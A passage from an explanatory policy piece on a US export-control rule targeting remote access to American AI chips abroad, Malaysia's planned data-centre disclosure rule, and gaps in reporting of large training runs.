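Feldgoise and Dohmen had advised waiting for allies before requiring training reports. With the remote-access rule, the United States instead acted alone and relied on other countries' need for American chips. This was quicker, and the rule applies to a data centre even if its own government has no such law. But it works only while operators want more American chips or fear American penalties.

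The rule also puts pressure on other governments. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. When BIS reviews licences for the five added countries, it also considers how good their export controls are and whether they help with enforcement, so a country that cooperates may get more chips.

Malaysia is already planning its own rule. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could use the number of chips to calculate the largest training run a data centre could complete in a given time, and its power use to help judge how busy the chips were. They would still need to know who the customers were and which chips were working together.

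Matching rules would matter most for developers that the remote-access rule leaves out. Jacaranda could rent 20,000 chips from a Malaysian company and train a model that turns out to be excellent at hacking. If Jacaranda had no clients in listed countries and didn't plan to offer the model in Europe, neither BIS's new rule nor the EU's AI Act would require anyone to report the run. A Malaysian law requiring cloud providers to report such runs would cover this one.
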